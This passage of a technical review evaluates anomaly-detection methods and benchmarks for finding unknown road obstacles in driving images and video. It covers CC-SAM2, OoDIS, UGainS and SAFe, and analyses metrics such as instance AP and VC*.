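Rai and colleagues tested two methods of their own alongside the existing ones. Both use SAM 2, a large model that outlines an object in a video and follows it using a memory of earlier frames. SAM 2 was trained on millions of outlines but doesn't label what it outlines, so it can't determine on its own whether an object belongs to a known class.

The first detector, CC-SAM2 (class-conditioned SAM 2), adds a new output stage to the original model, and only this stage is trained, on pairs of consecutive frames. It produces one mask for each known class instead of masks for unnamed objects. A pixel's anomaly score is the negative of its highest value in any of these masks, so pixels that fit no known class get a high score.

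The second, HM2F-Video, uses only SAM 2's image encoder, which turns pictures into features, and connects it to the output stage of Mask2Former-Video. Mask2Former-Video is a segmentation model that predicts up to 100 candidate masks spanning several frames, each with a probability for every class. HM2F-Video's anomaly score at each pixel is 1 minus the highest class value there. Here too the encoder needed retraining, as pixel AP on SOS was 3.30 with a frozen encoder and 53.89 after retraining.

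Neither model uses examples of unknown objects in training, which is a point in favour of CC-SAM2. Three of the stronger image methods in the comparison, Mask2Anomaly, EAM and RbA, do train on such examples, made by pasting objects from other photographs into street scenes.

The table gives pixel AP and VC* on the four sets for some of the methods. The first four process single frames, and the last four process video.

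| | Lost and Found: AP / VC* | SOS: AP / VC* | Lidar-SOD: AP / VC* | AsRO: AP / VC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.73 / 0.00 | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.39 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| Max Logit | 10.39 / 52.11 | 74.44 / 60.21 | 1.80 / 37.53 | not run |
| Mask2Anomaly | 14.99 / 48.86 | 64.81 / 52.42 | 2.55 / 26.36 | 0.44 / 0.02 |
| EAM | 7.33 / 49.33 | 71.76 / 43.75 | 5.10 / 37.81 | 0.72 / 1.62 |
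| RbA | 43.01 / 36.54 | 86.19 / 44.70 | 2.05 / 23.99 | not run |
| Mask2Former-Video | 60.51 / 35.06 | 57.23 / 43.13 | 1.09 / 20.37 | 0.50 / 1.85 |
| DVIS | 59.91 / 25.24 | 14.22 / 26.85 | 1.00 / 15.84 | 0.68 / 1.03 |
| HM2F-Video | 54.00 / 32.43 | 1.23 / 7.93 (doubtful) | 1.23 / 13.80 | not run |
| CC-SAM2 | 57.83 / 54.15 | 79.24 / 43.27 | 14.00 / 40.48 | 2.13 / 8.28 |

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on all four sets, ranging from 3.69% on SOS to 25.56% on Lidar-SOD, and the best VC* on every set except SOS. Image methods are better at finding whole obstacles on the three older sets. On Lidar-SOD, for example, region F1 is 14.90 for EAM and 3.25 for CC-SAM2. No method succeeds at this on AsRO, where every region F1 is below 0.5 out of 100, including 0.48 for CC-SAM2 and 0.47 for EAM.

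The HM2F-Video row for SOS is almost certainly a mistake. Six of its seven values, including AuROC, FPR95 and region F1, match those for Lidar-SOD to the second decimal. The row also contradicts Rai and colleagues' separate experiment on SOS, where the same model reached the pixel AP of 53.89 mentioned above. The true pixel AP is probably near 54, but the correct VC* is unknown.

CC-SAM2's results show a smaller discrepancy. Its pixel AP on SOS is 79.24 in the main comparison and 65.29 in another experiment that appears to use the same setting, while its AuROC is almost the same in both (99.24 and 99.16). If these results come from two training runs of one model, a ten-point gap in pixel AP between two methods on SOS may be due to chance.

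### Does the video input help?

Rai and colleagues conclude that image methods do better on short sequences and video methods on long ones. Their evidence for long sequences is essentially limited to AsRO, where they ran only two image methods and left out RbA and Max Logit, which had the best pixel AP and the best VC* on SOS. Of the three video methods on AsRO, only CC-SAM2 stands out. Mask2Former-Video and DVIS are no better than EAM in pixel AP and about equal to it in VC*.

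CC-SAM2 differs from the others in more than its use of video. It has SAM 2's encoder, which learned from far more varied pictures than the encoders of the image methods. To isolate the effect of time, one would run CC-SAM2 on single frames and compare, but Rai and colleagues did not include that test. They did try longer inputs on SOS:

| Input frames | Pixel AP | FPR95 (%) | Region F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
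| 2 | 65.29 | 3.48 | 26.26 |
| 4 | 42.63 | 2.71 | 25.64 |
| 8 | 16.92 | 6.13 | 2.71 |

The detector worked best with two input frames and got worse with more. Rai and colleagues suspect that frames a third of a second apart have too little in common and that denser video would help. This is possible, although neighbouring frames in SOS look much alike because the vehicle is so slow. Since the best version uses only two frames, it gains nothing from a sequence having a thousand. Its lead on AsRO must have another cause, and the encoder is the obvious candidate.

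The image methods may also have been at a disadvantage. Rai and colleagues retrained them, and RbA got an FPR95 of 7.67% and a region F1 of 7.47 on SOS, while Varghese and colleagues list 0.33% and 53.58 for RbA on the same dataset. The frames differ slightly, but dropping the smallest obstacles should have made the task easier. Varghese and colleagues also list PixOOD, an image method from 2024, with a pixel AP of 94.76 and an FPR95 of 0.18%, both much better than CC-SAM2's results. So far, then, there is only weak evidence that video input improves obstacle detection. We don't yet know whether it makes the answers steadier, because nobody has computed VC* for these stronger image methods.

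### Are AsRO's obstacles unknown?

Detectors score low on AsRO's busy Chinese streets partly because obstacles make up only about 0.02% of the scored pixels. CC-SAM2's FPR95 of 3.90% would be decent elsewhere, but here it means the detector flags roughly 200 normal pixels for every obstacle pixel it catches.

The choice of obstacles is a more serious problem. The detectors were trained on Cityscapes images or videos, and the Cityscapes classes include poles, bicycles, motorcycles and riders. AsRO therefore counts a miss when a detector correctly recognises a road pole as a pole. A tricycle is arguably a kind of bicycle or motorcycle. Cones and dustbins have no class of their own, but they are common in German cities, so the training data probably contained many unlabelled ones. Rai and colleagues do not report results by type of obstacle, so it is unclear how much the doubtful types lower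 the scores.

Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, had to make the same decision for ISSU, a dataset of Indian road scenes. They count traffic cones and short poles on the road as anomalies, along with animals, tyres, piles of sand and deep potholes. They exclude auto-rickshaws from the scoring because these are everyday traffic in India. Under the same rules, AsRO's cones would count as anomalies and its tricycles would probably be excluded.

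### ISSU's video clips

ISSU labels all 19 Cityscapes classes as well as the anomalies, and it has one test part with separate images and one with video. The video part has 103 dashcam clips, each beginning and ending with a frame in which the anomaly is visible. The clips last 8.5 seconds on average and add up to 21,118 frames. ISSU labels 1,140 of these frames, about 11 per clip or one every 0.8 seconds.

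That spacing is too wide for VC. A car at 30 km/h covers more than six metres between two labelled frames, enough for the 30 cm box to move entirely outside its previous outline in the image if it starts within 30 metres. Laskar and colleagues score each labelled frame on its own and don't measure consistency. They released the unlabelled frames mainly for work on detectors that adapt to a new camera while in use. So although ISSU is a video dataset, in its present form it does not test whether a detector's answers are steady.

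The dashcam clips also help show how detectors cope with a worse camera, which is a related problem. Their pictures are of lower quality than the training pictures, and scores drop sharply. EAM, trained on other Indian images without any pasted objects, had a pixel AP of 77.1 on the separate images and 45.2 on the clips. Low light affects 24% of the labelled frames in the clips and 13% of the separate images, but it explains little of the drop, because Laskar and colleagues found a similar gap in daylight alone (77.7 against 47.5). Anomalies also fill less of the picture in the clips (1.2% against 2.2%), which lowers pixel AP by itself, so the camera is probably not the only cause.

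Delić and colleagues report the best results on the clips when only the road surface is scored, which is easier than scoring the full picture. Their detector has a pixel AP of 87.4 and an FPR95 of 4.4% after training on Indian images, and 85.8 and 4.8% after training only on Cityscapes. On the full picture, its pixel AP after Cityscapes training is 28.7.

### Detectors and tests from 2026

None of this shows whether the newest detectors are steady, because most of them still process each video frame separately. Delić and colleagues leave consistency over time to future work. Their method needs 7.7 seconds per image on a professional graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres. Processing every frame of an average-length ISSU clip would take about 27 minutes.

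The detector of Varghese and colleagues also works frame by frame. It uses SAM 2 to outline the road and treats areas inside the road where SAM 2 has low confidence as possible obstacles. A second model estimates depth from the image so that the method can discard areas that lie flat on the road, such as manhole covers. A tracker then links the remaining regions and accepts a new obstacle only after finding it in several consecutive frames. SAM 2 could follow obstacles through the video with its own memory, but Varghese and colleagues chose a separate tracker so that each part could be tested and replaced independently, and so that it used only current and past frames. The result was unsteady, with the centres of matched obstacles on average 86 pixels away from the true centres on SOS and 408 pixels away on the moving obstacles of WOS.

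UNO-SAM2, which appears in the same comparison, does use SAM 2 to carry outlines from frame to frame. Its average centre error is the smallest of the methods listed, at 2.15 pixels on SOS and 3.98 on WOS. It also has the best MOTA on both, at 0.44 and 0.37. PixOOD has nearly the same MOTA on SOS (0.41) but 0.00 on WOS, so carrying outlines forward seems to help most when obstacles move. This is the best evidence so far that video makes detections steadier, though the two systems also differ in how they detect obstacles. UNO-SAM2 also uses future frames, which is fine for searching old recordings but not for driving, where the car must react before those frames are recorded.

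*WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, November 2026) may allow better comparisons. It uses real recordings from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, with about 670 different 3D models inserted. The objects have 980 tracks and 53,452 masks in 21,300 images from five cameras that record at the same time. A detector has to give each object one identity over time and keep it when the object moves from one camera's view to another's. The score follows identities, so a detector loses no points just because an object moves across the image, which avoids the main flaw of VC. Mohan and colleagues report that current methods have great difficulty locating the unknown objects and keeping their identities consistent.

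All the objects inserted in WayPOP stand still, as in SOS, and a few of them intersect with real cars or pedestrians. Smaller objects are placed near the car and larger ones further away. This keeps most objects visible, but it leaves out much of the hardest case in driving, small and distant objects, where detections are most likely to appear and disappear between frames.

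## How is a detector scored when it must find each unknown object separately?

The baseline tracker for the video tests merges flagged regions that lie close together, so two dogs walking side by side can end up as one obstacle. OoDIS, the benchmark that Nekrasov and colleagues put online in 2024, penalises such merging. A detector must give each unknown object its own outline and confidence value. At least three methods for the task already existed, but they were hard to compare because each team had scored its method differently.

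### New labels for old pictures

OoDIS reuses the 787 test images of the three standard image sets, which Nekrasov and colleagues relabelled object by object. They keep the new labels private, so entrants upload their predictions to a server. Another 140 images have public labels for development. Of these, 100 come from Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and Chan and colleagues had released the other 40 as samples with their two sets.

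| | Test images | Connected regions in the old labels | Objects in OoDIS | Objects per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 262 | 739 | 7.4 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 412 | 388 (in 327 images) | 557 | 1.4 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | – | 439 | 1.6 |

RoadAnomaly21 changed most, because a single region in its old labels could be a whole group of touching animals. The increase for RoadObstacle21 is harder to interpret because OoDIS also uses more images of that set. It uses 412, apparently including 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather that Chan and colleagues had left out of their own experiments. At the old rate of regions per image, 412 images would contain about 489 regions, so the extra images probably explain around 100 of the 169 additional objects, and the new labelling only about 70.

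### What counts as one object

The OoDIS labellers outlined every animal individually, even in flocks of several dozen sheep. Many other datasets allow a group label for crowds too dense to separate, and their scoring skips those groups. OoDIS has no group label, so a detector is still expected to find a sheep that is half hidden behind another.

In Fishyscapes Lost and Found, stacked boxes also count as separate objects, so a detector that outlines the whole stack as one object loses points. This rule is debatable, because a car has to avoid the stack however many boxes it contains.

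The evaluation ignores regions that the labellers could not assign to a known class or to an anomaly. Nekrasov and colleagues mention bridges, advertising posts, the backs of street signs and areas too dark to make out. The evaluation also ignores gaps inside objects with complicated shapes, so a detector can fill the spaces between the rungs of a ladder or leave them open. It discards predictions that overlap heavily with ignored regions.

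RoadObstacle21 still scores detectors only on the road itself, so a sofa left on the pavement would not affect the score. In RoadAnomaly21, the detector would have to find it.

### What entrants may train on

Entrants may use the 19 Cityscapes classes as their known classes and add other data, such as COCO photographs, to create artificial anomalies. Nekrasov and colleagues expect entrants not to train a model directly to outline the unknown objects, because a car's developers could not list those objects in advance. The researchers report whether each method used artificial anomalies and whether it relied on an additional pretrained network.

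This leaves entrants a lot of freedom. COCO's categories include sheep, cows and dogs, so a detector may have been trained to flag some of the same kinds of animal that count as unknown in OoDIS. *Prior2Former* (2025), which presents a rival method, criticises two strong entries for depending on outlier data and external models that specifically target the benchmark's anomalies.

It's hard to tell how much such an overlap helps. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on street scenes into which an image generator had painted unusual objects. Of the 90 types of painted object, 20 also occur in the test sets. When they removed those 20 and retrained, one detector lost at most 1.5 points of AP on any test set. The other lost 3.6 points on Lost and Found, but it lost 4.1 points there when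 they removed 20 types that occur in none of the tests. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from less varied training examples. However, both detectors had been pretrained on large photo collections, and removing the painted animals did not remove what the detectors had already learned about animals.

Their detectors also have a different list of known classes, namely six types of vehicle and pedestrians from the NuImages dataset. Methods on the same leaderboard can therefore differ in which classes they treat as known.

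### Average precision for whole objects

To compute instance AP, the evaluation sorts all of a detector's predictions for a set of images by confidence, then checks them against the labels, starting with the most confident. A prediction is a hit if its IoU with a labelled object reaches a required minimum and no earlier prediction has matched that object. Any other prediction is a false alarm, including a duplicate outline of an object the detector has already found.

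Suppose a small test contains four unknown objects and a detector makes five predictions:

| Confidence | Result | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | hit | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | false alarm | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | hit | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | hit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | false alarm | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Each hit raises recall by 0.25, so the area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.25 × (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75) = 0.60. (Evaluation programs differ slightly in how they join the points.) If the detector had given its first false alarm the highest confidence, the area would drop to 0.48. The last false alarm has no effect because it comes after all the hits.

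The evaluation repeats this for ten IoU requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the average is the instance AP. AP50 is the result at 0.50 only. Nekrasov and colleagues adapted the procedure from Cityscapes, whose public scoring script uses the same ten values. If a test had only one object and a detector outlined it with an IoU of 0.72, the detector would meet five of the ten requirements, so its AP50 would be 100 and its AP would be 50.

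Instance AP depends on more than the quality of the anomaly scores. A detector that scores pixels has to turn those scores into separate outlines before submission, which usually means choosing a threshold without access to the test labels. Delić and colleagues chose theirs on validation images. Pixel AP avoids this choice by using every threshold on the test set. Instance AP still uses every cut-off for the confidence values, so a detector in a car would need one more threshold than the test requires. The confidence values also have to be comparable between pictures. If a detector generally gives higher values in snowy scenes, its false alarms there can rank above its correct detections elsewhere.

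### Merged objects

Suppose twelve sheep of equal size stand close together, and a detector draws one mask that tightly follows the outside of the flock. Its pixel AP is nearly perfect because the mask covers all the sheep and almost nothing else. But each sheep fills only a twelfth of the mask, so its IoU with the mask is at most about 0.08. The evaluation counts one false alarm and twelve misses, and the instance AP is zero. The region count of Chan and colleagues would give a much better score because it doesn't penalize merging.

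However, instance AP doesn't penalize all merging equally. If one mask covers two sheep and the nearer one fills 72% of it, the mask counts as a hit on that sheep at five of the ten IoU requirements. At each of these, the detector has found one of two objects with no false alarm ranked above it, so its AP is 50. At the other five its AP is zero. The average for the pair is therefore 25, even though the detector has not separated the sheep.

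### Small objects

Small objects need very precise outlines. If an object's box is 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 2 pixels too far right and 2 pixels too low, they share 8 × 8 = 64 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 64 = 136, so the IoU is 0.47. That is below even the lowest requirement, so the object counts as missed and the prediction as a false alarm. For a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the same shift gives an IoU of 9,604/10,396 = 0.92, which passes nine of the ten requirements.

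The highest requirements are hardly meaningful for such small objects, because the score also depends on how accurate the labels are. If a labeller outlines the small box one pixel too wide on every side, the label covers 144 pixels instead of 100. A detector that marks exactly the right 100 pixels then gets an IoU of only 0.69.

OoDIS counts objects as small as 10 pixels. Nekrasov and colleagues included such tiny objects because a car needs to notice distant obstacles early enough to react. For the region count, the earlier standard procedure of Chan and colleagues discarded predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 50 pixels in RoadObstacle21, limits based on the smallest labelled regions.

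That is a good reason to count them, but a weaker reason to require exact outlines. An object two pixels wide and five high has an IoU of only 0.33 with a prediction that is one pixel too far to the side. At that distance, a car mostly needs a warning that something is on the road and roughly where, so a detector could be useful and still be scored as having missed the object. AP50 reduces this problem but does not remove it. Nekrasov and colleagues also report results separately for objects below 1,000 pixels, between 1,000 and 10,000, and above 10,000, which helps show at which sizes a detector fails.

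### Outlines and boxes

OoDIS has a second ranking for detectors that draw rectangular boxes. It opened in July 2024 and has no closing date. Nekrasov and colleagues converted the labelled outlines into boxes and kept the same measures.

A small error in an object's mask can cause a large error in its bounding box. For example, a dog's body might fill 100 by 60 pixels, with a tail that sticks out another 30 pixels but is only 4 pixels thick. A mask that misses the tail still has an IoU of 0.98, but its box is 100 pixels wide instead of 130, so the box IoU is only 0.77. The same detector can therefore have quite different scores in the two rankings.

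A box detector can also give an unknown object no score at all. It learns to treat everything outside its classes as background, so it may draw no box around a fallen ladder, whereas a pixel detector scores every part of the picture. According to Ilyas and colleagues, most earlier methods only judge whether the boxes that a detector has already drawn contain known or unknown objects, so they can't recover an object that has no box. In OoDIS, an object without a box counts as a miss.

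OoDIS measures how well detectors locate unknown objects. Ilyas and colleagues call it the only public benchmark that does, which seems too strong, since CODA also scores boxes around rare objects and PANIC, a later benchmark, scores outlines.

### How the three sets become one score

Nekrasov and colleagues compute AP for each of the three sets and average the results, weighted by number of images. RoadObstacle21 gets 52% of the weight, Fishyscapes Lost and Found 35% and RoadAnomaly21 13%, although RoadAnomaly21 contains 43% of the objects. A 10-point improvement on RoadAnomaly21 therefore raises the overall score by 1.3 points, while the same improvement on RoadObstacle21 raises it by 5.2.

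Weighting by images can be justified, because forty sheep in one picture are a single situation for the car, and a score weighted by objects would depend heavily on a few flocks. Flocks still have a large influence within RoadAnomaly21, though, because AP pools all the objects in a set, and one picture of forty sheep would contain about 5% of that set's objects.

The weighting also makes the overall score a weaker test of whether a detector can separate individual objects, which is what OoDIS was meant to measure. The two sets that make up 87% of the score have about one and a half objects per picture, so there is often nothing to separate. A detector could reach a high overall score mainly by outlining single small obstacles well. Its result on RoadAnomaly21 alone is a better measure of whether it can tell animals in a group apart.

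### Recall and the number of predictions

The box ranking also includes average recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds when it may submit only a limited number of predictions per picture, averaged over the ten IoU requirements. AR1 counts only the detector's most confident prediction in each picture, AR10 its top ten and AR100 its top hundred. False alarms lower these scores only by taking places that correct predictions could have filled.

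AR1 can't come close to 100 on these datasets because it counts only one prediction per picture. Even a perfect detector finds at most 100 of the 739 objects in RoadAnomaly21, or 14%. The limits are 74% for RoadObstacle21 and 63% for Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and the weighted average of the three is about 62%.

Nekrasov and colleagues also compare AR10 with AR100. The best of the first three methods found 39.07% of the objects with ten predictions per picture and 41.45% with a hundred, and they conclude from the small difference that the methods can hardly deal with crowded scenes. This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. If a third of the objects in RoadAnomaly21 were beyond the tenth in their picture, and no picture in the other sets had more than ten objects, a perfect detector would gain 33 points on RoadAnomaly21 from the extra predictions but only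 about 4 points overall. A comparison within RoadAnomaly21 would be much more informative.

The other measure is predictions per frame (PPF), the average number of predictions a detector makes per picture. It complements AP, which ignores false alarms ranked below all the hits. OoDIS has about 2.2 objects per picture, so a detector with a PPF of 12 averages at least nine false alarms or duplicates per picture. A low PPF isn't good in itself, since a detector that never flags anything has a PPF of zero.

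### What the scores leave out

OoDIS scores detectors only on unknown objects. It counts a car flagged as unknown as a false alarm, but it does not penalise a detector for becoming worse at recognising cars. Ilyas and colleagues measured that effect separately and found that adding a class for unknown objects lowered their detector's average AP on known classes by 2.0 points, and its AP on bicycles by 3.5 points.

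Another limitation is that the labels don't state what kind of object each one is. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with PANIC, a set of images recorded from a car in Bonn. PANIC has 679 hidden test images and 58 categories that Cityscapes lacks, with 4,029 labelled objects in total. Because the labels give each object's category, the test can also check whether a detector recognises objects in different images as the same new kind. None of the unknown categories in the test images occurs in the validation images, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test objects. PANIC doesn't solve the problem of known classes, however, because it treats everything known as a single area when it scores separate objects.

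PANIC's measure for separate objects is Panoptic Quality (PQ):

PQ = sum of the IoUs of all hits / (hits + ½ false alarms + ½ misses)

PQ does not use confidence values, so every prediction counts. In the example with four objects and five predictions, if the three hits have an average IoU of 0.8, the PQ is 2.4/4.5 = 0.53. Dropping the least confident false alarm raises the PQ to 0.60 but leaves the AP unchanged. PQ is therefore closer to measuring what a car's planning software would receive, since the detector has to decide beforehand which predictions to pass on.

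Sodano and colleagues, like Nekrasov and colleagues, value separating objects because it helps with tracking them and predicting their movement. OoDIS can't test tracking or prediction because it has no consecutive frames. A detector might separate twelve sheep in one picture and merge half of them a moment later without any effect on its score.

The pictures are a further limitation. Anyone can download them, so only the labels are secret, and a person can easily recognise most of the objects by eye. The RoadAnomaly21 pictures come from the web, so they could also be in the training data of large vision models. Ilyas and colleagues point out that these pictures differ from a car camera's in viewpoint and object size. Each one also contains at least one anomaly, whereas a car on an ordinary drive sees mostly roads without any. A detector's false alarms in RoadAnomaly21 therefore give little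 indication of how often it would brake unnecessarily.

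## How well can current methods pick out individual unknown objects?

An anomaly detector produces a map of pixel scores, but the OoDIS benchmark requires a list of separate objects. In 2024, Nekrasov and colleagues evaluated on it three methods that differ mainly in how they turn the map into a list.

### Three ways to turn scores into objects

U3HS groups pixels by a learned similarity. Gasperini, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2022), in *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge*, trained it without any examples of unknown objects. For each pixel, the network outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ for every known class *k*, and the anomaly score is its uncertainty:

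uncertainty = K / Σ (*e*ₖ + 1), summed over the K known classes

With 19 classes and no evidence for any of them, the uncertainty is 19/19 = 1. With 171 units of evidence for road and none for the other classes, it is 19/190 = 0.1. U3HS flags a pixel if its uncertainty is at least three standard deviations above the training pixels' average.

The network also gives each pixel an embedding, a list of eight numbers. Training makes the embeddings similar for pixels in the same car or pedestrian and different for pixels in different objects, in the hope that this carries over to objects the network has never seen. DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that finds dense clusters, then groups the flagged pixels by their embeddings, and each cluster becomes an object. Flagged pixels outside every cluster go back to their known class. Since the clustering compares embeddings, it can join the two visible halves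 of an animal behind a lamp post.

Mask2Anomaly goes by position instead. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Mask2Anomaly*, built it on Mask2Former, which, like its video version, proposes masks with a probability for each class. To find unknown objects, Mask2Anomaly takes four steps:

1. It finds the background, meaning everything that no known-class mask covers with confidence.
2. It groups touching background pixels into connected regions.
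3. It measures the overlap between each region and each of the network's masks.
4. If a region overlaps strongly with a mask, it computes the entropy of that mask's class probabilities twice, once over countable things such as cars and once over surfaces such as sky. It accepts the region as an unknown object if the entropy is higher for the surfaces.

The last two steps remove false alarms, but no step can split a region, so two cows whose outlines touch remain one object.

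UGainS leaves the outlining to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), the forerunner of SAM 2, which outlines whatever lies under a point that a user clicks on. Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues (2023), in *UGainS*, replaced the user with an anomaly detector:

1. RbA, the detector that the video tests also used, adds up how strongly the known-class masks claim each pixel and puts a minus sign in front. A pixel firmly inside a road mask gets about −1, and a pixel that no mask claims gets about 0.
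2. UGainS picks 50 of the high-scoring pixels by farthest point sampling, which keeps adding the pixel farthest from those already chosen. This spreads the points out, so small regions get some too.
3. SAM suggests three masks for each point, and UGainS keeps the most probable one.
4. The average RbA score inside a mask becomes its confidence.
5. UGainS deletes masks that largely duplicate a more confident one.

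The last step is essential because several points usually land on the same object. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, instance AP was 6.12 without this step and 29.75 with it.

### The first OoDIS results

Nekrasov, Hermans and Leibe worked on both UGainS and OoDIS, so the benchmark and its best early entry come largely from the same group. The developers of Mask2Anomaly submitted their own predictions. U3HS's code was not public, so the OoDIS team reimplemented the method together with its developers. In the table, average recall and the number of predictions come from the box ranking.

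| | U3HS | Mask2Anomaly | UGainS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask AP | 0.19 | 13.73 | 25.19 |
| Mask AP50 | 0.58 | 24.30 | 42.81 |
| Mask AP, objects under 1,000 pixels | 0.15 | 1.32 | 8.50 |
| Mask AP, 1,000 to 10,000 pixels | 0.08 | 30.29 | 34.43 |
| Mask AP, over 10,000 pixels | 0.05 | 32.19 | 17.41 |
| Box AP | 0.16 | 1.24 | 11.14 |
| AR1 (boxes) | 1.08 | 0.09 | 14.98 |
| AR10 (boxes) | 1.82 | 18.87 | 39.07 |
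| Predictions per picture | 3.80 | 9.74 | 12.36 |

U3HS responds to the unknown objects, but its outlines are too rough to count as hits. Gasperini and colleagues had already seen why on the older Lost and Found pictures, where the strict threshold often left only a few pixels on a small object, or none. Their method also flagged fences and other unusual structures because its training did not link high uncertainty specifically to unknown objects.

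All three methods do poorly on objects under 1,000 pixels (about 32 by 32). The object must first have a high anomaly score, and the outline of such a small object has to be almost exact. In the validation images, UGainS's 50 points landed on only 72% of the objects, so the rest had hardly any chance of getting a mask. Randomly picked points landed on only 60%, because most of them fell on large objects.

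Mask2Anomaly has almost twice the AP of UGainS on the largest objects, probably because SAM can outline parts of objects as well as whole ones. Several points land on a cow close to the camera, and SAM may return the whole cow for one point and only its head for another. The two masks overlap too little for UGainS to treat them as duplicates, so the head remains as a false alarm. Treating each connected region as one object avoids this problem and makes large objects that stand alone easy to find. This explanation fits the experiments of Nekrasov and colleagues, in which instance AP on the validation images fell from 30.82 with 20 points to 24.44 with 300, as the additional points produced many small masks along the edges of objects.

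At least ten of the 12 predictions that UGainS makes per picture are false alarms or duplicates. This is partly because the OoDIS team set low confidence thresholds to get many predictions. However, only 35% of UGainS's points on the validation images landed on an unknown object. U3HS makes the fewest predictions, and nearly all of them are wrong.

Box scores are lower than mask scores, partly because boxes are more sensitive to small errors, but that can hardly explain why Mask2Anomaly's AP drops from 13.73 for masks to 1.24 for boxes. Its ten most confident boxes per picture find 19% of the objects, yet the single most confident box is almost never right (AR1 of 0.09), so the boxes must be ranked very poorly. A mask AP of 13.73 would be hard to reach if the masks were ranked the same way, so the submission may have made a mistake in converting masks to boxes or in assigning the boxes' confidence.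 The box score is probably a poor measure of what Mask2Anomaly can do.

### How much depends on outside data

UGainS and Mask2Anomaly both learned from pasted COCO objects, and SAM learned from about 1.1 billion outlines. *Prior2Former*, from 2025, has the best result among the compared methods that use neither outliers nor an external model, but it scores much lower than UGainS and Mask2Anomaly. For each pixel and mask, its network predicts evidence α that the pixel belongs to the mask and evidence β that it does not. The probability is α/(α + β), and a pixel is uncertain if there is no strong evidence that it belongs to any mask. As in U3HS, DBSCAN then clusters the uncertain pixels, but it uses features that the segmentation network already computes, so the network needs no extra training to separate objects.

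The table gives mask AP on the three parts of OoDIS. Delić and colleagues report only the three separate scores for their method, SAFe, so its mean is calculated here with the benchmark's weights.

| | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS (2022) | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Prior2Former (2025) | 5.60 | 0.59 | 2.25 | 3.21 |
| Mask2Anomaly (2023) | 11.73 | 4.78 | 17.23 | 13.73 |
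| UGainS (2023) | 27.14 | 11.42 | 27.22 | 25.19 |
| SAFe (2026) | 32.6 | 17.7 | 41.7 | 35.5 |

The large gap between Prior2Former and the other methods may arise because an outline model has learned what separates objects from their surroundings in general, which would be a legitimate advantage. It may also arise because the model is familiar with boxes and sheep, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. A car's developers need to know whether the advantage would persist with objects that are also rare in SAM's training pictures, and none of the OoDIS scores measures that.

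### SAFe

SAFe, published by Delić and colleagues in September 2026, computes anomaly scores using two DINOv3 vision networks, which learned from unlabelled photographs, without training them further. One network is good at recognising large objects and the other preserves local detail. SAFe uses a separate density model for each of three sets of features to estimate how probable each feature is under the 19 Cityscapes classes, then puts the results on a common scale and adds them up.

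The resulting map is coarse, with one value for every 16 by 16 pixels. SAFe sharpens it with SAM 3, a successor of SAM that also accepts text:

1. It places a regular grid of points over the whole picture, and SAM 3 outlines whatever is under them, known or unknown.
2. It averages the anomaly score inside each mask and spreads that average over the mask's pixels.
3. It asks SAM 3 for "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky" and gives those areas the lowest score in the picture.
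4. It applies a threshold and groups the remaining pixels into connected regions.
5. For each region, it looks for the mask that fits best, with an IoU of at least 0.5. It then keeps adding masks as long as each covers at least 10% of the area that is still uncovered.

UGainS outlines objects only where the scores are high, while SAFe outlines everything first and then chooses among the outlines. With SAFe, an object therefore doesn't need a high score at one particular pixel to get an outline. The text prompts also avoid the problem of describing unknown objects, because they name five known surfaces instead.

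SAFe separates touching objects in its last step. If two equally large sheep form one region, the procedure can select one mask and then the other. But with twelve equally large sheep, each mask covers only 8.3% of the region, which is below the 10% limit, so the rule as described would add none of them. Flocks like this could be one reason why SAFe's AP on RoadAnomaly21 is still only 17.7. SAFe does much better on RoadObstacle21, where most pictures contain one or two objects.

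The use of SAM 3 is expensive, accounting for about three quarters of the 7.7 seconds that SAFe needs per picture.

### Better scores or better outlines?

Nekrasov and colleagues tested UGainS in ways that partly separate these two sources of error. In one experiment, they placed a single point at the centre of every labelled object, so that SAM always knew where to look. They also tried a dense grid of points and different confidence values. These are the results on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images:

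| Where the points are | Confidence of each mask | Instance AP | AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of each true object | SAM's own estimate of mask quality | 49.94 | 77.56 |
| Centre of each true object | Average RbA score | 36.18 | 60.60 |
| 50 points in high-scoring areas | Average RbA score | 29.75 | 48.35 |
| Grid of 32 by 32 points | Average RbA score | 17.02 | 24.60 |

Even with perfect points, instance AP is only about 50 out of 100, because SAM's outline from a single point does not match the label closely enough. Using RbA's anomaly scores as confidence lowers AP by another 14 points, mostly because RbA gives some objects low scores, which puts them low in the ranking. Having to find the objects lowers AP by six more. This breakdown is approximate, because the real method gets several attempts at each object and a different order of experiments would divide the loss differently.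 Still, in 2023 outlines had more room for improvement than the search for places to put the points.

This doesn't make anomaly scores unimportant. With the same points-and-SAM procedure, instance AP ranged from 2.69 to 29.75 depending on which of five scoring methods supplied the map. Three of them are listed here by their pixel AP before refinement and their instance AP afterwards:

- Maximised Entropy: 41.31 and 12.16
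- DenseHybrid: 69.78 and 27.49
- RbA: 75.61 and 29.75

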